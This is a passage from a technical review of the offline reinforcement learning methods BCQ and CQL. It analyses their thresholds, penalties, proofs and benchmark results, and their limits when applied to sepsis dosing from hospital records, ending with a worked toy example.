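The discrete version is much simpler, but it drops the weighted minimum of two Q-networks, which penalizes states where the two estimates disagree. It uses Double DQN instead, which corrects for overestimation in general but has no comparable penalty, so the algorithm relies more heavily on τ.

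Implementations also differ in what they compare with the threshold, so the same threshold can produce quite different policies in two papers. Sun and Tang exclude doses whose estimated probability is below a cutoff, without first dividing that probability by the probability of the most likely dose. If clinicians chose evenly among 12 doses, each would have a probability of about 8 percent. A 10 percent cutoff on the probability itself would exclude all of them, whereas the same cutoff on the ratio would allow all of them.

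### Results on simulated robots

In the original experiments, Fujimoto and colleagues tested continuous BCQ on the three kinds of robot data on which DDPG had failed, and on a dataset of imperfect demonstrations. For the demonstrations, experts recorded 100,000 transitions while acting at random 30 percent of the time and adding heavy noise to their other actions. The researchers compared BCQ with DDPG, a version of DQN, and two behaviour clones.

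BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the policy that generated the data in every case, and it used one set of settings throughout. Its value estimates on Hopper stayed stable, unlike those of DDPG and DQN. The clones did best on clean expert data. On the noisy demonstrations, the clones and the standard reinforcement learning methods all did poorly, while BCQ clearly outperformed the noisy demonstrator. One of the clones was BCQ's own generative model used alone, so BCQ's advantage over it must come from the added Q-values, which separate the expert's good actions from the random ones.

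Like DDPG, BCQ learned the two very simple tasks from 5,000 random steps. A policy trained to copy those steps would only have moved at random, so BCQ does more than imitate when the data contain enough variety.

The researchers also tried replacing the behaviour model with groups of four or ten Q-networks trained on expert data. They made the policy choose actions to which the networks gave similar values, but networks can also give similar values to actions missing from the training data. The value estimates became stable, but the policy still strayed from the expert's actions and did worse than BCQ.

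*PLAS* (2020), also by robotics researchers, uses the same components differently. Its policy chooses the vector that BCQ feeds into the decoder at random, rather than the action itself, so any choice produces an action that is plausible under the decoder. BCQ and other constraint methods performed worse in its experiments, probably because their constraints are hard to satisfy or to balance against the benefits of generalising. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) treats BCQ's perturbation network as optional.

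### The Atari benchmark

The main test of the discrete version used nine Atari games. In each game, Fujimoto and colleagues trained a DQN agent online for 10 million steps, which left it only partly trained, and then used it to record 10 million new transitions. In 80 percent of episodes the agent took a random action a fifth of the time, and in the rest it almost never did. The offline agents then trained on these data with three random seeds. BCQ used τ = 0.3 throughout.

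In every game, BCQ beat three standard methods (DQN, QR-DQN and REM) and KL-Control, which penalises a policy for moving away from a behaviour model. QR-DQN was the best of the standard methods but generally did worse than the noisy policy that had generated the data. KL-Control often started well, then collapsed as its value estimates diverged downwards. The researchers did little tuning for any method, so a better-tuned KL-Control might have performed well for longer.

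On most games, however, BCQ only matched the recording agent without its added noise. Fujimoto and colleagues describe this as closer to robust imitation than to true offline reinforcement learning. The threshold τ may explain this result. About 16 percent of the recorded actions were random, so in a game with 18 actions, the agent's preferred action has a probability of about 85 percent and every other action about 0.9 percent. Each of the others is roughly 1 percent as likely as the preferred one, far below the 30 percent that τ requires. Even with only four actions, the figure is under 5 percent. With a perfectly accurate behaviour model, BCQ could choose only the action the agent would have taken without noise in each state.

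The real behaviour model is less exact because it pools similar screens in which the agent preferred different actions, so the Q-values have some influence. But a plain behaviour clone that always picks the most likely action would filter out the noise in much the same way. The benchmark didn't include one, so its results don't show how much BCQ's Q-values contributed.

The result applies only partly to hospitals. The Atari data came from one slightly noisy agent, whereas hospital records combine the decisions of many clinicians who often disagree. More doses therefore pass BCQ's threshold, which gives it more room both to improve on the recorded decisions and to make errors.

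### When the behaviour model is wrong

The τ rule is guaranteed to stop BCQ from using the Q-value of a truly unsupported action only if the behaviour model G is exact. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the rule as a hard constraint that always prevents this, but G is estimated from the same records and can err in two ways. *Offline Reinforcement Learning via High-Fidelity Generative Behavior Modeling* (2022) explains that a model that produces actions outside the data reintroduces extrapolation error, while one that misses recorded actions leaves the policy with too few actions to choose from.

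If the model overestimates how likely clinicians are to give a rare dose, the dose can pass the threshold, and BCQ then includes it in the maximum even though few records support its Q-value. BCQ is most likely to choose the dose when that Q-value is too high. If the model underestimates a dose's probability enough to put it below the threshold, BCQ can't choose it, even if the patients who received it did well. Both errors are most likely for rare doses, which models trained to imitate clinicians predict less reliably than common ones.

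BCQ also recommends a dose for patients unlike anyone in the records. A neural classifier always returns 25 probabilities that add up to 1, even for these patients, and with any τ below 1, the most likely dose always passes the relative threshold. The rule doesn't flag recommendations that have no basis in the records.

The original robot experiments probably include an example of a faulty behaviour model. With slightly different settings, BCQ's value estimates on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, sometimes became unstable after 750,000 or more training steps. Fujimoto and colleagues suspected that the generative model had begun to propose actions outside the data, but they did not test this. The policy still performed well because it kept choosing among actions that roughly imitated those in the data. A policy can therefore perform well while its Q-values are wrong, which matters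 in medicine if anyone reads the Q-value as a chance of survival.

*Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) raises the same concern about variational autoencoders, and adds that they cannot reliably detect unsupported actions because they can generate such actions themselves. Later researchers have mostly responded with better models. *High-Fidelity Generative Behavior Modeling* uses a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step to produce an action. Diffusion models can represent several distinct habits in the same state, whereas a single bell curve would peak between them. If half the surgeons in a hospital operate at once and the other half wait a week, the curve would peak at three or four days, when perhaps nobody operates. *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (2024), a survey, describes another variant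 that adds a network to correct the autoencoder's output.

For 25 discrete doses, a simpler model may be enough. Sun and Tang compared a neural network with their nearest-neighbour model as the behaviour model for BCQ. They fitted the nearest-neighbour model before training and then left it unchanged. It gives a dose a probability of exactly zero if none of the similar patients received it, which a neural classifier never does. Their best and most stable policies overall came from the nearest-neighbour model with 1-hour and 2-hour windows. However, they also used this model to evaluate the policies, which may have favoured those trained with it.

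### What the threshold measures

Even with a perfect behaviour model, the relative rule has a problem because it uses τ to compare how often clinicians chose different doses, regardless of how many patients received them.

BCQ can exclude a treatment with ample evidence while allowing another with hardly any, because τ limits how rare an action can be relative to the most common one, regardless of how many records it has. Suppose clinicians in one state gave dose A in 800 windows and dose B in 200. Dose B is 25 percent as likely as dose A, so τ = 0.3 excludes it despite 200 records of its effects. In another state with 100 windows, the most common dose has 20 records and a less common one has 7. The less common dose is 35 percent as likely, so BCQ allows it.

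More generally, no alternative can pass once the likeliest action has a probability above 1/(1 + τ), which is about 77 percent for τ = 0.3. In such states BCQ copies the clinicians regardless of how patients fared. This can be reasonable, because when nearly all doctors agree, they may have a good reason that the records don't show, and the few patients treated differently may have been unusual. But doctors can also agree on a harmful habit, and BCQ cannot discover this because it defers to them in these states. The rule is most permissive where doctors disagree, but their disagreement may only mean that the patients are complicated and the state describes them poorly.

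Changing τ does not solve the problem. Raising it excludes poorly recorded doses in states where clinicians' choices were divided, but it also makes the policy imitate clinicians more. Lowering it to just under 0.25 lets BCQ consider dose B in the first state, but it also admits any dose with five or six records in the second. As τ falls further, doses with even fewer records qualify and the overestimates return. Because the same τ applies in every state, the best value for one kind of patient may be poor for another.

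BCQ's performance can depend heavily on its settings. In *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*, Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2022) trained BCQ on 1,000 simulated sepsis patients, using thresholds (τ) of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and several network sizes and training lengths. The best combination scored 7.86 in the simulator, but the 95 percent confidence interval across all combinations ran from −10.8 to −0.73. The best BCQ policy far outperformed the best behaviour clone, which scored −7.42, but a typical BCQ policy scored much lower than the best one. These figures don't isolate the effect of τ, because the other settings varied too. Choosing good settings is difficult without a simulator or a trial.

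*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that BCQ cannot discover the best action in a state if the behaviour policy never takes it there, no matter how many records there are. This limit holds at any threshold. For a treatment policy the restriction is intended, since the records contain no evidence that a dose never given in that state is safe there.

### Rarely visited states

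*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) identified a related failure that no choice of τ prevents. BCQ checks whether an action is common in a state, but not whether the state itself is common. If only three patients ever reached some state, and all three got the same dose and survived, that dose has an estimated probability near 1 and passes any threshold. Its estimated value is close to that of certain survival, and bootstrapping carries this value back to earlier decisions that lead to the state.

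Each algorithm was run 100 times on datasets of different sizes from two very small decision processes. BCQL often missed the best policy because it bootstrapped from states with few records. In one process, the older algorithms got worse at first as the data grew. The smallest datasets contained no rare events, somewhat larger datasets contained a few misleading ones, and only very large datasets contained enough to correct the error.

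Their remedy, MBS-QI, applies a filter to the state and action together:

ζ(s, a) = 1 if μ̂(s, a) ≥ b, and 0 otherwise

Here μ̂(s, a) is the estimated share of all records that have this state and this action, and b is a threshold. The algorithm multiplies every Q-value in the target by ζ, so a rarely recorded pair counts as 0. It applies the filter again when it picks the final action. Liu and colleagues prove that the method finds approximately the best policy among those that stay within frequently recorded states and actions. Unlike Theorem 4, their result allows random transitions, but it needs a good estimate of μ̂, which is hard to get when a state consists of many continuous numbers.

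The remedy also assumes that 0 is the lowest possible return. The AI Clinician uses a negative reward for death, so poorly recorded doses would gain the same false advantage that untried doses have in plain Q-learning. A researcher would first have to shift the rewards.

The extra filter does not guarantee better results in practice. In the simulated sepsis task, the best MBS-QI policy that Nie and colleagues trained scored 7.42, slightly below BCQ's best. MBS-QI varied less across settings than BCQ, with a narrower interval of −7.34 to −2.26, but it was not better overall.

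### BCQ in recent work

Sepsis researchers still use discrete BCQ. Sun and Tang based their 2025 study of window lengths on it, and *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) presents it as the way to keep Q-learning from valuing actions that are not in the data.

*Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics with Factored Action Spaces* (2025) adapts BCQ to actions with several parts, such as a sepsis dose of fluid and a vasopressor. It trains a Q-network and a behaviour model for each part, in addition to the usual networks for complete actions. It also learns models of the rewards and of how states change, because an offline algorithm can't collect new samples to fill gaps in the data. In the sepsis task, each part has 5 options, compared with 25 for complete actions, so each option has more records. However, a combination can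 be dangerous even if both of its parts are common.

Few recent studies rank BCQ against newer methods on medical tasks. *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chose CQL as its main algorithm after CQL scored higher than DQN and IQL on EpiCare, a benchmark of simulated treatment. IQL, or implicit Q-learning, learns only from the values of recorded actions. The EpiCare result supports CQL over those two methods but doesn't show how BCQ would compare.

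*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the batch constraint as BCQ's lasting contribution and the exact architecture as secondary. It recommends strong constraints for narrow datasets, while CQL or IQL often suits mixed data. Hospital records can be both narrow and mixed, since clinicians may nearly all agree on how to treat one kind of patient but disagree about another.

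*A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes CQL for continuous doses, where the τ rule cannot be applied directly because there is no finite list of actions to compare. CQL's penalty can still leave high values on weakly supported treatments, so the benchmark also includes a guarded version that separately measures how well the data support a treatment. This brings CQL closer to the idea behind BCQ.

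## How conservative Q-learning works and where it breaks

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced CQL, which, unlike BCQ, takes the maximum Q-value over all actions. CQL adds a penalty to the training loss that should make the Q-values of unsupported actions too low for those actions to be chosen. It needs no separate behaviour model, so it avoids one of BCQ's main sources of error.

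### Building the penalty

The ordinary Q-learning loss is an average over the recorded transitions, written E_D:

½ · E_D[ ( Q(s, a) − target )² ]

This loss leaves the Q-values of unrecorded actions uncorrected, so Kumar and colleagues add a penalty, which they build in three steps.

The first step lowers Q-values. It takes a distribution μ(a | s) over the actions in each recorded state and adds the average Q-value under μ to the loss:

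α · E[ Q(s, a) ], with s from the records and a from μ

The weight α sets how much the penalty counts relative to the ordinary loss. The penalty uses only states from the records because Q-learning's targets use no other states, though the targets can include unfamiliar actions.

For a recorded action, the squared error keeps the Q-value from falling indefinitely. In a table, the two terms balance at

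Q(s, a) = target − α · μ(a | s) / π_β(a | s)

where π_β is the behaviour policy. An action loses the most value if μ chooses it often and clinicians rarely did.

This first form lowers well-recorded actions too. The second step therefore subtracts the average Q-value of the recorded actions, so that training raises them:

α · ( E[ Q(s, a) ] with a from μ − E[ Q(s, a) ] with a from the records )

In a table, the result is now

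Q(s, a) = target − α · ( μ(a | s) / π_β(a | s) − 1 )

Conservative Q-learning lowers an action's estimated value only if the policy μ chooses it more often than clinicians did, and raises it if μ chooses it less often. These changes average to zero when weighted by how often clinicians chose each action.

The last step chooses μ. The most dangerous actions are those with the highest Q-values, since the policy will pick them. Kumar and colleagues let μ be the distribution that makes the penalty largest, plus a bonus for spreading its choices (its entropy). The solution gives each action a probability proportional to exp Q(s, a), known as a softmax. The first term then becomes a log-sum-exp, and the usual CQL loss is

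α · E_D[ log Σₐ′ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ] + ½ · E_D[ ( Q(s, a) − target )² ]

The log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the maximum. If all 25 doses have a Q-value of 80, the log-sum-exp is 80 + ln 25, or about 83.2. If one dose has a value of 90 and the rest have 80, it is almost exactly 90. In that case, the penalty is close to zero if clinicians gave the dose valued at 90, and about 10 if they gave one of the others. Training mainly lowers the highest value and raises the value of the recorded dose.

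With a finite list of actions, this penalty is the same as the loss used to train a classifier to imitate clinicians, with the Q-values as the classifier's scores. CQL therefore combines Q-learning with behaviour cloning, weighted by α. At α = 0 it is ordinary Q-learning, and as α grows, its policy approaches one that always picks the dose clinicians gave most often in each state. Raising BCQ's threshold τ shifts its policy in a similar way.

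### The two versions of the algorithm

The Q-learning version suits the sepsis task because a computer can calculate the log-sum-exp exactly by summing over the 25 doses. The learning target is still r + γ · maxₐ′ Q_target(s′, a′), with the maximum over all 25 doses, so the method relies on the penalty to lower Q-values that are too high. Kumar and colleagues built this version on QR-DQN, one of the standard methods that Agarwal and colleagues had tested on Atari.

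The actor-critic version handles continuous actions. The critic trains on the CQL loss, and its target uses the action the actor proposes for the next state. Kumar and colleagues needed about 20 lines of code to add the penalty to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that also rewards the actor for keeping its actions varied.

The actor-critic version can't sum over infinitely many actions, so it estimates the log-sum-exp from a sample. In each state, it draws 10 actions uniformly at random and 10 from the actor, then weights each by the inverse of its probability of being drawn. Lin and colleagues also draw 10 actions from the actor's choices for the next state.

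Kumar and colleagues tested another variant, CQL(ρ), which replaces the log-sum-exp with a weighted average of Q-values for actions drawn from the previous policy. CQL(ρ) gives more weight to actions with higher Q-values and avoids weighting by inverse probabilities.

### What the theorems prove

The first form of the penalty gives the strongest bound. If α is large enough, then with high probability every Q-value in a recorded state is at or below its true value under the policy π being evaluated. Each step of a patient's future adds some penalty, which lowers the estimate, and some sampling error, which may raise it. Both accumulate with discounting, and α is large enough when the total penalty outweighs the total error.

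The second form guarantees less about individual actions. When μ equals π, only the policy's expected value in each state is sure to be too low. Averaging the table's penalty over the policy's own choices gives α times

D(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · ( π(a | s) / π_β(a | s) − 1 ) = Σₐ ( π(a | s) − π_β(a | s) )² / π_β(a | s)

Each term on the right-hand side is a square divided by a positive number, so the sum can't be negative. It is zero only if the policy matches the behaviour policy exactly.

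Suppose clinicians gave dose A to 80 percent of patients in some state and dose B to 20 percent, and the policy under evaluation always gives B. The penalty lowers the Q-value of B by α · (1/0.2 − 1) = 4α and raises the Q-value of A by α. The estimate of the policy's value is then too low, as intended, but the Q-value of A may be too high. Kumar and colleagues accept this because it gives a tighter bound on the policy's value. They also prove that the term that raises Q-values has to use the behaviour policy, because any other distribution would make the value estimates of some policies too high.

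The usual loss uses the softmax of the Q-values for μ instead of the policy itself. Another theorem shows that the bound still holds if the actor stays close enough to this softmax, which requires the actor to change slowly. Kumar and colleagues therefore gave the actor a lower learning rate (0.00003) than the critic (0.0003 or 0.0001). The Q-learning version always picks the highest-valued action, so the softmax is close to its policy only where one Q-value is clearly above the rest.

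CQL is also gap-expanding: with a large enough α, the penalty raises the average Q-value of the behaviour policy's actions relative to that of μ's actions. This can cancel the error when the network overrates an unsupported dose, but it can also make an unsupported dose that really is better look worse.

Kumar and colleagues also show that CQL maximises the return in the decision process built from the batch, minus α/(1 − γ) times the average of D(s). From this they derive a safe-improvement guarantee, under which the learned policy's true return is, with high probability, at least the behaviour policy's true return minus an error ζ. This error equals a sampling term minus the learned policy's improvement over the behaviour policy in the process built from the batch. The sampling term shrinks as the square root of the number of records per state increases, and it grows with the number of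 actions and with how far the policy departs from the clinicians' choices.

This CQL guarantee allows transitions to be random, as patients' responses are, while BCQ's guarantee for incomplete data does not. But it is of little numerical use in the sepsis task, because its sampling term contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99, and the average state in the AI Clinician's table has only about 320 windows.

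### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume that the recorded behaviour gives every action some probability in every recorded state. Hospital records don't meet this condition, since clinicians never gave some doses to some kinds of patient. When Q-values are stored in a table, the squared-error term doesn't cover unrecorded doses, so nothing offsets the penalty, and it lowers their Q-values for as long as training continues. The policy will avoid these doses, as it should, but the size of their Q-values becomes meaningless. Kumar and colleagues note that one can clip Q-values at ±2R_max/(1 − γ), where R_max is the largest possible reward. For a survival reward of 100 and γ = 0.99, that limit is ±20,000.

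In a neural network, shared weights may limit how far an unrecorded dose's Q-value falls, or they may lower the Q-values of other doses too. The proofs reveal little about either effect because they cover only tables, linear models and networks that behave almost like linear models during training. Kumar and colleagues leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

The other main assumption is that α is large enough for the number of records. The sampling error that the first form has to cover in one step is at most

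C · R_max / ( (1 − γ) · √N(s, a) )

where N(s, a) is the number of records of the action in that state and C depends on the required confidence and on how much outcomes vary. With a reward of 100, γ = 0.99 and ten records, this is about 3,200 times C. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* puts the usual fixed values of α between 1 and 10. The two figures come from tasks with different rewards, but they suggest that the α used in practice is often far below what the proof requires.

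For the second form, the required α also grows as the policy gets closer to the clinicians' choices, because it contains 1/D(s). CQL therefore has the same weakness as BCQ in rarely visited states. If the few patients in such a state all received the same dose, a policy that always gives that dose there has D(s) = 0 and incurs no penalty, so no finite α can stop a few lucky outcomes from inflating its estimated value.

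Like BCQ, CQL doesn't account for the absolute number of records behind a dose. Its penalty depends on the fraction of records in which clinicians chose that dose. A dose with 500 records out of 10,000 gets the same penalty as one with a single record out of 20, if μ gives both the same probability. Kumar and colleagues describe a modification that divides the penalty by N(s, a) instead, so that it disappears as records accumulate. The usual CQL loss doesn't include this change.

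### The original experiments

Kumar and colleagues tested the actor-critic version of CQL on D4RL, a collection of fixed datasets from simulated robots. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. The main tables compare CQL with SAC, behaviour cloning and two methods that constrain the policy. BEAR limits the statistical distance between the learned policy's actions and the recorded ones, and BRAC penalises that distance in the actor's loss (BRAC-p) or in the Q-values as well (BRAC-v). The scores for the other methods came from the D4RL paper. The tables don't include BCQ, so they can't be used to compare it with CQL.

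On data from a single policy, CQL was about as good as the best alternative. Its largest gains came on mixtures of random and expert data.

| Dataset | Best other method | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium policy | 45.5 (BRAC-v) | 44.4 |
| Hopper, medium policy | 47.6 (BEAR) | 58.0 |
| Walker2d, medium policy | 81.3 (BRAC-v) | 79.2 |
| HalfCheetah, random and expert | 53.0 (SAC) | 92.5 |
| Hopper, random and expert | 11.1 (BRAC-v) | 110.5 |
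| Walker2d, random and expert | 2.7 (BRAC-v) | 91.1 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 111.9 (cloning) | 111.0 |

The last row shows that a mixture doesn't guarantee an advantage, since cloning did equally well there. CQL's apparent success on Walker2d's medium and expert mixture is also doubtful. CQL scored 98.7 and the best alternative scored 11.3, but all five comparison scores are identical to those for a different Walker2d dataset, which suggests a copying mistake.

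AntMaze tests whether a method can combine parts of several poor routes into a good one that takes a four-legged robot to a goal. On the four medium and large mazes, CQL scored between 14.9 and 61.2. Every other method scored 0, except BEAR, which scored 8.0 on one maze. On eight tasks with a 24-joint robot hand, the better CQL variant beat cloning on six, though many scores were close to zero. Cloning was clearly ahead on one task, at 56.9 to 40.3.

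Kumar and colleagues tested the Q-learning version on five Atari games, using the same logged data as Agarwal and colleagues. With 1 percent of the records, the amount at which the unrestricted methods had collapsed, CQL beat QR-DQN and REM on all five games. On Q*bert it scored 14,012, while the better of the other two scored 384. With 10 percent of the records, CQL was ahead on only three of the five games. Kumar and colleagues used α = 4 for the smaller datasets and α = 1 for the larger ones, which fits the theory that more data require a smaller penalty.

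They also checked the Q-values for three Hopper datasets by comparing the average value each method predicted for its policy with the discounted return the policy actually earned. The table gives the predicted value minus the actual return.

| Hopper dataset | CQL | CQL, first form | Lowest of 20 Q-networks | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert | −43 | −151 | +24,050 | +66 |
| Mixed | −11 | −23 | +2,470 | +1,399 |
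| Medium | −7 | −157 | +885,000 | +4 |

Only the two forms of CQL underestimated the return on all three datasets, and the usual form's estimates were much closer to the true return than the first form's. Taking the lowest estimate from a group of networks fell far short of preventing overestimation.

BEAR also overestimated each time, even though it kept its policy close to the data. Constraining the policy doesn't directly correct the Q-values of other actions. Kumar and colleagues tracked this during training by comparing the recorded action's Q-value with the highest Q-value among a set of random actions. On Hopper data from an expert, BEAR assigned the best random action a higher value than the recorded one, and the difference kept growing. BEAR's policy eventually got worse with further training. CQL generally assigned the recorded action the higher value, and its policy did not decline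 this way. These results support the gap-expansion theorem, but this test did not include BCQ either.

CQL deliberately distorts its Q-values by an amount that depends on how common each action was in the data, so they can provide a bound on the true value without estimating it accurately.

### When the penalty is too strong

An over-conservative policy stays so close to what clinicians did that it misses better treatments that are adequately recorded. The formula for D(s) shows how this can happen. If a policy always chooses an action that has probability p in the records, then D(s) = 1/p − 1. D(s) is therefore 1 for an action in half of a state's records and 9 for an action in a tenth of them. A good but uncommon action needs a much larger advantage to be chosen, even if it has thousands of records.

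In *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021) tested CQL on imbalanced data. They mixed expert and random records for Walker2d and HalfCheetah, the kind of mixture on which CQL had done best in 2020. Each dataset had a million transitions, 50 to 90 percent of them random. They trained CQL for a million updates with four random seeds, and its score fell as the random share rose.

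Excess conservatism is one possible cause, since the random records make the expert's actions less common. But the total size was fixed, so the expert data also shrank from 500,000 transitions to 100,000, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Adding random records to a fixed amount of expert data would have been a cleaner test.

Zhang and colleagues respond partly by rebalancing the data. They group similar transitions into clusters and train more often on the small clusters, which may contain the rare good decisions. They also penalise unsupported actions more strongly around rare records, because these are the least reliable.

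They also weaken the penalty itself by multiplying the term that raises the values of recorded actions by 1 + δ(s), where δ(s) is the smaller of D(s) and a tolerance Δ. The average penalty on the policy is then α · (D(s) − δ(s)), which is zero when D(s) is within the tolerance and α · (D(s) − Δ) when it is above. This gives the policy room to depart from the data, but within the tolerance the penalty no longer offsets sampling error. Choosing Δ therefore involves the same trade-off as choosing α.

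Two later variants limit the penalty in different ways. Cal-QL, a calibrated version by Nakamoto and colleagues (2023), stops lowering an action's Q-value once it falls below the estimated value of a reference policy, such as the behaviour policy. It is mainly meant for agents that will continue learning online, where very low initial values can slow learning. *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning* instead trains the values of unsupported actions towards the best Q-value among the actions that a behaviour model proposes. This gives unsupported actions no clear advantage, but doesn't push their values far below the others. The drawback is that the method, like BCQ, depends on a behaviour model.

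### Sensitivity and noise

The best α differs between tasks. *CODS* (2026), a study of how to select training data, uses α = 5 for Hopper and Walker2d and α = 10 for HalfCheetah. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which combines CQL's penalty with targets that span several steps, describes 5 and 10 as typical but also tries 1.

The scale of the rewards is part of the reason. In the table formula, the penalty subtracts points from the Q-value without adjusting for the range of possible values. If a researcher gives a reward of 1 for survival instead of 100, the same α is a hundred times as strong relative to the rewards. When all the Q-values lie between 0 and 1, the softmax also spreads almost evenly over the 25 doses, so the penalty no longer concentrates on the dose with the highest Q-value. An α from one paper therefore can't be interpreted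 without the reward used with it. *CODS* rescales the AntMaze rewards by a factor of 10 for CQL.

Kumar and colleagues also tried adjusting α automatically. α rises when the gap between the log-sum-exp and the average Q-value of the recorded actions exceeds a threshold set by the researcher, and falls towards zero when it doesn't. This worked better than a fixed α = 5 on the robot locomotion tasks and far better on AntMaze. But the researcher still has to choose a threshold that suits the task and the reward scale. Kumar and colleagues used 10 for locomotion and 5 for the robot hand and a kitchen task.

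Researchers usually tune such settings by running the policy, which a hospital cannot do. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026), a study of how well offline agents cope with unfamiliar situations, tested penalty weights of 0.5, 5 and 10 with three learning rates and three batch sizes. It used five seeds for each combination, for a total of 135 training runs, and selected the settings that scored highest in training situations and 100 separate validation situations.

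In large action spaces, the log-sum-exp has to be estimated from sampled actions, which adds noise. The exponential turns a 10-point difference between two Q-values into a factor of about 22,000, so a single sampled action can dominate the estimate. With a 24-joint hand, 10 random actions will rarely include one with a high value. Kumar and colleagues found that CQL(ρ), which avoids the inverse-probability weights, trained more steadily on the hand tasks but did much worse than the usual form on the harder mazes. Sampling noise doesn't affect the sepsis task, where the sum has only 25 terms and can be computed exactly.

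Results can also vary from one run to the next. *RankQ* (2026) reports that rerunning the code released with Cal-QL produced very high variance between random seeds for both CQL and Cal-QL on several D4RL tasks, contrary to the Cal-QL paper. An average over a few runs may therefore be a poor guide to how the one policy put into use would perform.

### Do the original gains hold?

In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) rewrote a range of offline methods in a consistent style so that differences in the surrounding code would not affect the comparison. They ran each method with five seeds on 15 locomotion datasets. Their CQL builds on SAC-N, a version of SAC that uses the lowest estimate from a larger group of critics. The table compares their results with the 2020 scores. "Mixed" is the older name for the medium-replay datasets, which contain the experience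 an agent gathered during training.

| Dataset | CQL, 2020 | CQL, 2025 | Cloning, 2025 | SAC-N, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | 104.8 | 3.3 | 93.0 | 98.8 |
| Hopper, expert | 109.9 | 1.4 | 109.5 | 93.8 |
| Walker2d, expert | 153.9 | 2.4 | 108.5 | 3.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 62.4 | 66.1 | 59.4 | 103.4 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 111.0 | 12.2 | 53.6 | 90.5 |
| Walker2d, medium and expert | 98.7 | 88.9 | 108.1 | 114.8 |
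| HalfCheetah, mixed | 46.2 | 55.2 | 37.3 | 57.4 |
| Hopper, mixed | 48.6 | 103.0 | 25.0 | 101.9 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 26.7 | 79.1 | 23.8 | 82.3 |

The gains hold up best on the mixed datasets, where CQL still beats cloning by a wide margin and scores higher than it did in 2020. They are unreliable on datasets that include expert data. On Hopper's medium and expert mixture, CQL's score fell from 111.0 to 12.2, and on pure expert data it was close to zero for all three robots. Cloning beat CQL on six of the 15 datasets.

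Changes in the benchmark may explain some of the differences. Cloning's score on Hopper's medium and expert mixture fell from 111.9 in the 2020 paper to 53.6, which suggests that the data or how the clone was trained had changed. But on Hopper's expert data, cloning scored about 109 both times while CQL fell from 109.9 to 1.4, so the implementation or its settings are a more likely cause there. A strong enough penalty should make CQL imitate the expert, so a score near zero suggests that the penalty was too weak for those data or that training failed. Jackson and colleagues say that their versions match an earlier public library, so the problem may not be unique to their code.

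CQL did even worse against SAC-N, which has no CQL penalty but beat it on 12 of the 15 datasets and tied on one. In 2020, groups of up to 20 critics produced enormous overestimates. SAC-N allows up to 200, and with suitable settings the larger number seems to provide much of the caution that CQL's penalty was meant to add. Jackson and colleagues judged CQL's performance too poor to justify its complexity, so they left it out of their unified algorithm, which combines parts of many earlier methods.

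They also compared how many test episodes each method needed to find good settings, sampling settings from the ranges in the original papers. No method did well on all nine datasets. IQL and ReBRAC were the most consistent. ReBRAC is a later relative of BRAC that adds cloning terms to both the actor and the critic.

These reruns all used the actor-critic version of CQL on simulated robots. They give good reason to doubt the size of the 2020 gains and any claim that CQL works without careful tuning. They are weaker evidence about the Q-learning version with 25 doses, which has no actor to train and can compute the log-sum-exp exactly instead of estimating it from samples. That version still needs a suitable α and depends on how the network generalises to doses clinicians rarely gave.

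## Both methods worked through on one small dataset

BCQ's threshold τ and CQL's penalty weight α both control how far a policy can depart from the recorded treatments. Their effects are easy to compare on an invented dataset of 100 records, all from a single state. That state is the last treatment window before the outcome, when clinicians could choose among four doses. The only reward is a recovery score from 0 to 1 at the end of each record.

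| Dose | Records | Share of records | Mean recovery score | Q-value before any correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | 18 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C | 2 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| D | 0 | 0 | none | 1.30 (the network's guess) |

No window follows this one, so the targets contain no estimated Q-values. Ordinary training therefore moves the Q-value of each recorded dose to that dose's mean score. Dose D has no records, so no data corrects the network's estimate of its Q-value.

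Plain Q-learning picks D, with an estimated value of 1.30, although no patient can score above 1. With a discount of 0.99, the target for the previous window is 0.99 × 1.30, or about 1.29, which is also impossible and distorts the estimate for whatever dose the patient received there. Capping all Q-values at 1 would remove the impossible values, but D would then tie with C for the highest value.

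### BCQ on the example

The relative frequencies, which BCQ compares with τ, are 1 for A, 0.225 for B, 0.025 for C and 0 for D.

| τ | Allowed doses | Chosen dose | Target for the window before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | A | A | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | A, B | B | 0.79 |
| 0.02 | A, B, C | C | 0.99 |

BCQ doesn't change the Q-values in this state. D keeps its value of 1.30, but neither the policy nor the target uses it. C keeps its value of 1.00, which comes from two patients with perfect scores. Once τ is low enough to allow C, BCQ uses that value without reducing it, so the target for the preceding window is close to the value of certain full recovery.

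With exact frequencies, even τ = 0 excludes D, because 0 is not greater than 0. *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche, 2022) uses "at least τ" in the rule, which admits D at τ = 0. With a neural behaviour model, D can pass at higher thresholds too. If the model estimated probabilities of 0.80 for A and 0.01 for D, any τ below 0.0125 would allow D, and the policy would choose it.

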